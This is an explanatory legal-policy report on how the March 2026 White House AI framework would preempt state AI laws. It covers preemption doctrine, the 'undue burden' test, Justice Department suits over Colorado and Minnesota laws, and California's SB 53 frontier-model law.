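# Which state AI laws the March 2026 White House framework would preempt

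## The March 2026 framework and how federal law displaces state law

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on March 20, 2026, is a list of recommendations to Congress. It is a few pages long and has seven sections. Six concern children, local communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation and the workforce. In the seventh, the White House asks Congress to preempt (override with federal law) state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave certain other kinds of state law alone.

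The framework describes what the administration wants Congress to enact. It is not a statute, regulation or order, and it did not change any law. State AI statutes stay in force until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The framework names no state statute and defines none of its key terms, so which state laws it would preempt depends on how a lawyer reads each phrase.

Those readings affect many state laws. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an article by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that every state introduced AI legislation in 2025 and 38 states adopted some. Some of the state laws it describes require businesses to disclose that they are using AI, or to assess their systems for the risk of unlawful discrimination. Others require a patient's consent to certain clinical uses, or human oversight when an insurer decides whether to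 authorize treatment. Congress has passed no comparable federal law.

### How preemption works

Congress can override state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express and implied preemption, and divides the implied cases into field and conflict preemption.

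In express preemption, Congress includes a clause in a statute specifying which state laws the statute overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that this clause blocked a state from enforcing guidelines on airfare advertising.

Field preemption needs no such clause. Federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room. One example is the registration of foreign nationals. Pennsylvania required them to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card. The Court rejected that law in 1941 because a complete federal scheme already existed. In 2012 it rejected an Arizona law that only added a state penalty for breaking the federal registration rule.

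Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to comply with both a state law and a federal one. In the Court's example, if federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both, and the state law would be preempted. Conflict preemption also applies when a company could comply with both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

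The White House is asking for express preemption, whose reach depends heavily on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court reads the phrase "related to" broadly. It reads "covering", the word in the federal railroad safety statute, more narrowly, so that a federal rule displaces state law only if it largely takes over the same subject. In a 1993 case about a collision at a railroad crossing, federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train had been going too fast, but federal rules on crossings did not displace the claim that the operator had failed to maintain adequate warning devices.

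Drafters also choose between a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, and a ceiling, which does not. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor, leaving in place state laws that give consumers greater protection. The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act displaced certain California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could comply with both the state and federal rules.

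A savings clause lists state laws that the federal statute leaves in force, but it may not fully protect them. Federal vehicle-safety law, for example, has a clause preserving liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people often sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. The Court relied partly on the savings clause to hold that Congress had not expressly preempted the claim. But it still ruled against the plaintiffs, because their claim obstructed a federal policy of letting carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Courts could likewise find that a state AI law obstructs federal policy, even if a savings clause lists that law as protected.

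When a federal statute is unclear, the Court has sometimes applied a "presumption against preemption", under which federal law does not override the states' historic police powers (their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare) unless Congress made that purpose "clear and manifest". Adkins and colleagues found that the Court had applied the presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply to clauses that expressly preempt state law. By 2023 several federal appeals courts had stopped applying it to such clauses, but the Third Circuit still applied it in areas that states have historically regulated. If Congress enacted a vague preemption test for AI laws, whether a given state law survived could depend partly on which court heard the case.

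All of this requires federal law of some kind: the Constitution itself, a statute, or a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress. It usually requires a lawsuit too. Preemption is not self-executing, as Ropes & Gray put it, and companies must go on obeying a state AI law until a court invalidates it. The firm describes four ways to get the question before a judge:

- A company that a state accuses of breaking the law raises preemption as a defense.
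- A company facing a credible threat of enforcement sues the responsible state official first.
- Another state sues, if it can show that the law injures it.
- The federal government sues the state directly.

### From the moratorium to the framework

Congress considered preempting state AI laws twice in 2025 but did not do so. The first attempt was in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's budget bill. The House version would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules keep mainly non-budgetary measures out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, proposed requiring states to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funds.

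Members of both parties opposed the measure. *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, a post on the law firm Covington's Inside Privacy blog, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the measure would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions. Critics quoted in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* objected that the compromise would still have covered any state rule found to place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The general test in the White House's March 2026 framework uses very similar wording.

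The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Cruz himself voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against it. Cantwell explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

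In November 2025, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Congress left such language out of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the administration turned to executive action because of that omission.

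The result was Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. In the order, titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways federal communications and consumer-protection law might displace state rules.

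The order did not displace any state law. According to Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, a law firm alert, an executive order instructs the executive branch, and only Congress can give federal policy the force to override a state statute. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, agrees that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not delegated the power to preempt state laws to the president.

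The task force can still ask courts to strike down state laws under the Constitution. The order points to the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting trade across state lines. Bullock expects that argument to fail against the best-known state AI laws. He reads a 2023 Supreme Court decision to mean that a state generally violates the doctrine only if it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses, which he says these laws do not do. Ropes & Gray is also doubtful, for much the same reason.

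The framework grew out of Section 8 of the order, in which the president told his AI and cryptocurrency adviser and his science and technology adviser to draft a legislative recommendation that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. He also listed what they must not propose to preempt: otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The list ended with "other topics as shall be determined". Such a proposal would have no legal effect unless Congress enacted it, and Bullock thought congressional inaction was by far the most likely outcome.

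### What the White House asks for in Section VII

The preemption request is Section VII, the last section of the document. It contains one general test, two broad aims, three things states should not do, and three carve-outs, or kinds of state law that Congress should leave alone.

| Part of Section VII | What the White House recommends |
|---|---|
| General test | Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" |
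| Aim | States should not govern "areas better suited to the Federal Government" |
| Aim | State laws should not run against the national strategy of "global AI dominance" |
| Prohibition | States should not regulate AI development |
| Prohibition | States should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for things that are lawful without it |
| Prohibition | States should not penalize developers when a third party breaks the law with their models |
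| Carve-out | Police powers to enforce "laws of general applicability", including particular laws on children, fraud and consumer protection |
| Carve-out | Zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes |
| Carve-out | Rules for a state's own use of AI, in procurement or in services such as policing and schools |

The carve-outs follow the list in the executive order fairly closely. The main addition is protection for general laws, with fraud and consumer protection laws named as examples.

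It is much less clear how these parts fit together, because Section VII does not rank them. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to defraud people, and a state penalizes the chatbot's developer under an ordinary consumer-protection statute. The statute looks like a law of general applicability, which the first carve-out would save, but the penalty also looks like punishment for someone else's crime, which the third prohibition would rule out.

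It is also unclear whether the three prohibitions are examples of undue burdens or separate rules. Only the prohibition concerning lawful uses of AI contains the word "unduly". The one concerning development has no such qualifier, so read literally, it would preempt any state rule about how companies build AI models, even one that costs them very little to follow.

A bill would also have to be worded differently from the framework. The framework describes what states "should not be permitted" to do, but the Constitution lets Congress regulate private parties, not command states. Adkins and colleagues explain that courts therefore uphold a preemption clause only if its best reading gives rights to private actors or restricts them. The airline clause meets this test because it in effect gives airlines a right to set fares and routes free of state rules. An AI statute would have to do something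 similar for developers and users.

The framework also gives little detail about the federal standard that would replace state law. The White House calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", which sounds like a ceiling. It proposes some federal duties, mostly to protect children, but asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Courts infer field preemption from extensive federal regulation, and a statute on this model would contain little, so it would have to displace state law mostly through the wording of its preemption clause.

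### The law since March 2026

No such statute existed by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year as the executive order, the framework and a proposed FTC policy statement. The FTC released the proposed statement for comment on July 1. It argues that federal consumer-protection law already overrides, by implication, a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Ropes & Gray had anticipated the dispute, noting that states generally enforce their own consumer laws alongside the federal one and that lawyers have not traditionally viewed the federal law as displacing state law.

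Colorado changed its AI law without any ruling on preemption. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, a broad statute against algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before any court had decided either suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement built around notices to consumers. By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

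In January 2027, the question of preemption passes to a House with a Democratic majority, where the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, called on November 19 for it to set a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in force.

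## "Undue burden" as the general test

The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", without explaining how heavy a burden must be to count as undue, or who must bear it. The 2025 moratorium contained a similar phrase, but the Senate removed the measure before any court had to interpret the wording. According to *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a commentary on the law and policy website Just Security, the phrase has "no established meaning in federal preemption jurisprudence" and comes instead from dormant Commerce Clause law.

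### The phrase in constitutional law

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to restrict interstate trade, courts strike down nearly every state law that openly discriminates against out-of-state businesses. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court set out a more lenient test for laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant 31 miles away in California. The company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. Arizona wanted the fruit to carry the state's name so that its growers would get credit for good melons. The Court thought this interest too slight to justify the cost and ruled for the company.

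Under *Pike*, a judge upholds an even-handed law with a legitimate purpose unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The judge therefore has to estimate both the harm to trade between states and the good the law does at home. The word "clearly" favors the state, because a law survives when its burden and benefits are close.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these challenges harder to win. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to bear most of the cost. The producers did not argue that the law discriminated against them, and they lost 5 to 4. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that control business in other states.

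The justices disagreed about whether courts should balance a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues wrote that judges have no way to weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs. Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Six justices still accepted *Pike* balancing, so it remains the law, but higher costs for out-of-state companies are now weak evidence of an undue burden on their own. This decision led Bullock to expect Commerce Clause challenges to the best-known state AI laws to fail.

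If a court read an AI statute's "undue burden" clause the same way, the clause would preempt very few state laws. But a court would have little reason to read it that way, since a clause that merely repeated the Constitution would accomplish nothing.

The phrase has a second, better-known history in abortion law. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state regulation was an undue burden if it placed a "substantial obstacle" in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus was viable. Judges then disagreed about whether a regulation's benefits mattered. The Court weighed benefits against burdens in 2016, but in 2020 Chief Justice Roberts, whose vote decided the case, wrote that *Casey* called for no such weighing and that the size of the obstacle mattered instead. The disagreement was still unresolved when the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, even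 though judges had worked with the phrase for thirty years and had far more guidance than the framework offers.

### A burden on AI, with nothing to weigh against it

The Just Security commentary acknowledges that Congress could write the *Pike* test into an AI statute. It objects that the framework uses the test's vocabulary but omits both of its operative parts.

The framework is concerned with burdens on developing and using AI, whereas Commerce Clause cases concern burdens on interstate commerce. A compliance rule that does not impede trade between states, and is therefore constitutional, might still slow the adoption of AI enough to be an undue burden under the framework. The framework also has no counterpart to the "local benefits" in *Pike*, so a judge would consider a law's burden on AI companies and their customers but not its benefits to the state. Just Security argues that, for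 both reasons, the existing cases give courts no guidance on when a burden becomes undue.

A hypothetical law, with illustrative figures, shows how far the two tests can diverge. The law requires companies that sell AI software for screening rental applications to test it for errors every year and to give each rejected applicant a written reason. A hundred vendors sell such software in the state, 90 of them based elsewhere. Compliance costs each vendor $200,000 a year, or $20 million in all. Prices rise, and 15 percent of the landlords who used the software go back to reading applications by hand. In return, 8,000 applicants a year avoid a mistaken rejection that would have cost them $5,000 each in fees and temporary housing, a benefit of $40 million.

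The law would survive *Pike*. Even if a judge counted all of the out-of-state vendors' spending as a burden on interstate commerce, which is generous to the vendors after *Ross*, the burden would be $18 million against a benefit of $40 million. Under the framework as Just Security reads it, the judge would consider only the $20 million and the 15 percent fall in the use of AI, and could easily call that undue. The result would be the same if the law saved applicants $400 million, because the judge would not weigh the benefit.

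A law can also violate the Commerce Clause while placing only a trivial burden on AI. Suppose the legislature drops the written reasons and accepts a simple $1,000 test, but requires an in-state laboratory to run it, although laboratories elsewhere are just as good. This requirement is close to Arizona's packing order, and a court would probably strike it down.

| | Yearly testing and written reasons | Simple test, in-state laboratories only |
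|---|---|---|
| Cost to the 100 vendors | $20 million a year | $100,000 a year |
| Effect on use of AI | 15 percent of landlords stop | None |
| Benefit to the state's residents | $40 million a year | Insisting on a local laboratory adds nothing |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | Survives | Probably falls |
| Burden on AI alone | Could easily fall | Survives |

Just Security's point about the missing benefits is inferred from the framework's silence, though, and the framework leaves out most details. In ordinary English, an undue burden is one heavier than the circumstances warrant, and a judge can hardly decide what they warrant without looking at the law's purpose. A court could well read some balancing back into "undue," as the Supreme Court did with abortion regulations in 2016. The point about commerce is harder to answer, since the framework refers throughout to burdens on AI.

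A court might instead treat any state requirement beyond the federal standard as undue, because the framework calls for preempting undue burdens to secure a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework proposes so few federal duties that almost any state duty would be undue under this test.

### A test for courts or a label for the list

All this assumes that "undue burdens" is a free-standing test that judges would apply to individual state laws. Just Security reads it that way. But the phrase may only be a label for Section VII's three prohibitions, which would bar states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for lawful activity, or penalizing developers for what third parties do with their models.

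The choice matters most for laws about development. California and New York, for example, require developers of the largest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to publish a description of the risks they have identified and how they have dealt with them. If undue burden is a free-standing test, and the three prohibitions only illustrate it, California could defend its law by showing that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to write such a document. If the phrase is just a label for the three prohibitions, the law would be preempted because it regulates development, regardless of what compliance costs.

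Classifying a law as one about using AI does much less to settle whether it is preempted, because the prohibition itself repeats the word "unduly". Connecticut, for example, has required employers since October 1, 2026 to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). No lawyer quoted here has assessed that rule. In the framework's terms, it concerns how a business uses AI for something lawful, and it adds perhaps a sentence to a notice that the employer must file anyway. On either reading, somebody has to decide whether that addition is an undue burden.

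The two readings would also produce different kinds of litigation. With a free-standing test, both sides would bring evidence of costs, and one federal circuit might uphold a law that another would strike down. A list lets a judge decide many cases from the text of the state law alone. That helps companies that want a quick answer, and it may be why a drafter would prefer the list.

A drafter could also make the three prohibitions absolute and keep undue burden as a catch-all for other state AI laws. This version would preempt the most, because a law in a prohibited category would be preempted however small its burden, and any other law could still be preempted if its burden were undue.

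### How much state law the firms expect to fall

*Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, a client alert by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, gives the broadest estimate of preemption. The firm expects states to keep their generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child sexual abuse material, but concludes that legislation that follows the framework would preempt "all other state laws" on the use and development of AI.

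The firm reaches this conclusion from the three prohibitions, without separately examining burden, and applies it to many statutes. It says the framework would preempt the frontier-model laws of California and New York and Colorado's original AI Act. Kilpatrick also warns that the framework would preempt state protections like the rules in California, Colorado, New York, Utah and Maine that require some form of notice when a consumer is talking to a chatbot. The firm expects five states' laws restricting the unauthorized use of AI-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness to be preempted too, even if Congress never acts on the framework's suggestion of a federal replacement.

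Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), an alert by another law firm, gives a much milder estimate, that Congress would preempt "certain state AI laws while leaving significant authority with states". The firm's main reason is that most states and their attorneys general pursue AI developers under existing consumer-protection laws, which the framework would not preempt. But Cooley foresees "complex questions" about how far states could still legislate on AI safety, especially where safety rules affect how companies train their models.

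Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) at a third firm, Jenner & Block, emphasize in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework, unlike earlier proposals, "does not call for complete preemption". They point to the same carve-outs as Cooley but do not estimate how much authority the states would keep. They say the framework leaves "considerable uncertainty" about where Congress would draw the line.

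These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Kilpatrick is looking at statutes written specifically about AI, and Cooley mostly at the powers that attorneys general already use. A state could lose every AI statute it has and still sue an AI company for deceiving its customers. But Kilpatrick's reading would put at risk most of the nearly 100 AI measures that Just Security counts across 38 states. Legislators passed those measures because they thought existing laws were inadequate.

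The firms do seem to differ over AI-specific laws that regulate use and cost little to follow, such as chatbot notices. Kilpatrick's estimate goes further than the framework's text. The firm keeps the word "unduly" when it describes the prohibition on burdening lawful uses, but its conclusion about "all other state laws" omits the word, along with two of the three carve-outs, those for zoning and for a state's own use of AI. A low-cost disclosure rule would be preempted only if a court or Congress decided that any AI-specific duty is an undue burden. Cooley's "certain state AI laws" fits the framework's wording better, but the firm does not specify which laws it means, so a company could not use the estimate to decide which rules it might one day stop following.

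### What the administration has called burdensome

The administration's own complaints are some guide to what its drafters had in mind. Ropes & Gray picks out several in Executive Order 14365, including that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This burden comes from the number of laws and the differences between them, not from any single statute. A court that examined one state's law at a time might therefore never find it, or might find it in every law that differed from other states' laws, even one that cost little to comply with.

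Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the only state law that the order names. President Trump objected that the law would make AI models give false answers so that protected groups did not fare differently from other people. His objection is to the behavior the law would require of AI systems, so it would apply equally if compliance cost nothing.

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws was due by March 11, 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Neither type is defined by what a law costs. The department also had to identify laws for the Justice Department to challenge in court.

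A published list would have been the closest thing to an official definition of an undue burden. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, written the week before the deadline, predicted that the most likely first targets would be Colorado's Act and the frontier-model safety laws of California and New York. LawAI had also presumed that Colorado would be on the list. The deadline passed without publication, and *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reported that the list was still unreleased on April 29. It is unclear whether the department published it later in the year.

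The White House also objected to pending bills, including some from its own party. According to Axios, it wanted states to hold back "in almost all cases" until Congress passed a federal framework. An advocate in Utah blamed a mid-session White House memo for killing an AI bill there. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to the president to protest that officials were pressing states to abandon legislation on the risks at leading AI labs and on harms to young people. In Florida, the speaker of the House, who agreed with the White House, refused to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and the state Senate had passed. This pressure fits Kilpatrick's broad estimate better than Cooley's. But it came before the framework, and asking states to wait for Congress is not quite the same as judging each bill unduly burdensome.

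### The Justice Department's filings

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce first among the grounds for challenging state laws. No lawsuit followed until April 9, when xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, the federal government's first intervention against a state AI law.

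The department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not the Commerce Clause. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating that guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase "diversity". xAI's complaint did include a Commerce Clause claim, as HR Dive reported, along with claims about free speech, due process and equal protection. The government's complaint contained nothing about effects on other states, according to Cooper and colleagues. It did cite the administration's policy against "cumbersome regulation", as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) noted, but a policy is not a legal ground for striking down a statute.

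This may not have been the task force's work. The announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but does not mention the task force. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the connection (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The case paused almost as soon as the government joined it. On April 24, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case because the legislature might replace the law. Weiser stated in the motion that he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it (quoted in StateScoop, 2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge barred penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado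 AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

A Justice Department official boasted online that Colorado had "immediately caved", according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The judge had not ruled on whether the Act was constitutional, although NTD's headline makes the order sound like a court defeat for the state. Colorado repealed the Act in May, and its replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In October, Mills reported that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was still on hold. A federal proposal in July still singled out the old law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

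The department was more cautious in a Minnesota case. The state bans websites and software that let users turn a photograph of a real person into a realistic nude, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that Minnesota's ban reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Of the department's arguments in the two cases, that warning is closest to the framework's idea of a burden on AI.

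On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an online record of the case, he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. He also weighed the harms on each side. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State", given the undisputed harm such images do. Under the framework's test as Just Security reads it, a judge would have no reason to consider that harm.

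xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the ban on hold while the lawsuit continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. That order is temporary, and the claim behind it concerns free speech, so it provides no precedent on what makes a burden undue.

In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

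## State regulation of AI development

The White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, but the framework does not define "development". In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2026) thinks the ban "likely" refers to laws on creating AI models, as opposed to deploying or using them. Creating a model means gathering data, training the model on it, testing the result and building in safeguards. A company deploys a model by making it available to others, who then use it for tasks such as screening a bank's loan applications.

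OpenAI trains AI models, releases them and sells access to them. A state law that applied only to OpenAI and its competitors could therefore still be a law about deployment, for example if it required their chatbots to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Lawyers disagree about how far the ban would reach partly because some of them treat almost any duty on a developer as a regulation of development.

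The ban on state regulation of AI development isn't qualified by the word "unduly", and neither is the prohibition on penalizing developers for other people's crimes. But that prohibition covers only one kind of penalty, while development is the only whole subject that states would lose the power to regulate. The law firm Nelson Mullins writes in National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that states would be barred from regulating AI development, "period".

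### The "inherently interstate" argument

The White House gives a reason for only this one of the three prohibitions, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".

The argument that AI development is an interstate matter rests on how companies sell AI. A lab usually trains one model and offers it across the country, so a state law that changes how the lab trains the model changes the product everywhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts model development among the "inherently interstate matters" in AI policy. It warns that a company might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law.

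Some economic theory supports regulating AI development nationally. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, the best regulator of an issue is the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies. National rules work best where economies of scale are large, as in commercial aviation or drug development. Frontier AI fits because a lab pays for a training run once and can then sell the model in every state. The same theory favors state rules where markets vary from place to place and local regulators have the right expertise, which seems to better describe the use of AI in schools and clinics.

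Just Security accepts that AI is interstate and has geopolitical consequences, but replies that these facts support regulation by Congress without showing that the states must stay out. States regulate many goods made elsewhere for a national market, and the Supreme Court let California do so with pork in *Ross*. Congress may still displace state law on any subject that it may itself regulate. Excluding the states would be easier to accept if the White House proposed federal safety rules for frontier models, but Just Security finds no requirement in the framework that developers evaluate such models before releasing them.

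Congress has barred states from regulating a subject that it barely regulated itself. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cites the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress reduced federal control of fares and routes because it expected competition to serve passengers better, and prevented states from imposing their own controls. LawAI says the failed 2025 moratorium differed in scope, because it would have covered nearly any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A ban only on state regulation of AI development would be much closer to the airline statute, but harder to apply because "development" is harder to define than "fare".

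The free-market R Street Institute favors national rules, particularly for the largest developers. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* argues that without a national standard, the states with the most onerous laws, mainly California and New York, will set the rules for everyone. R Street would have Congress preempt only some state AI laws, "especially matters involving large frontier AI labs and models", and expects many other state policies to remain untouched or face only light limits. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, given on R Street's behalf, adds that Congress should not wait for judges to decide which state AI laws go too far. After *Ross*, those decisions could take a long time.

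The argument that AI development is interstate supports a narrower ban than the one the White House requested. It applies most clearly to frontier models, which a few companies train at enormous cost for customers everywhere. The framework's wording would also stop a state from regulating how a local start-up trains a small model to read X-rays for hospitals in that state, though much less of that activity crosses state lines.

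California accepted some of the same reasoning in SB 53, its frontier-model law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, includes a clause overriding city and county rules, adopted since January 1, 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California preferred a single statewide rule, which it wrote itself, to dozens of local ones. The law also makes some allowance for national security. Developers may redact published documents to protect it, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

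### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called the law the first of its kind because it imposes duties on companies that develop AI models instead of businesses that deploy them.

**Coverage.** California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

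SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations has quickly become outdated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that SB 53 also counts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a cutoff of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The company now recommends 10^25. SB 53 requires a state department to propose updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but California probably couldn't adopt them if Congress banned state regulation of AI development outright.

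A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan describes how the company handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The plan must cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output).

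California holds each company to the commitments in its own plan, without prescribing how much testing is enough. For example, a lab whose plan called for an outside evaluation before every release would break state law if it skipped one to meet a launch date.

Kraus considers these duties the more likely target for preemption if the White House mainly cares about development, because the plans cover parts of development such as cybersecurity and built-in safeguards.

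Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Kraus does not classify this duty. Based on the framework's wording alone, it looks mostly like regulation of deployment, because it applies at release and much of the report describes a finished product. The risk summaries fit that category less clearly because they describe work done before release.

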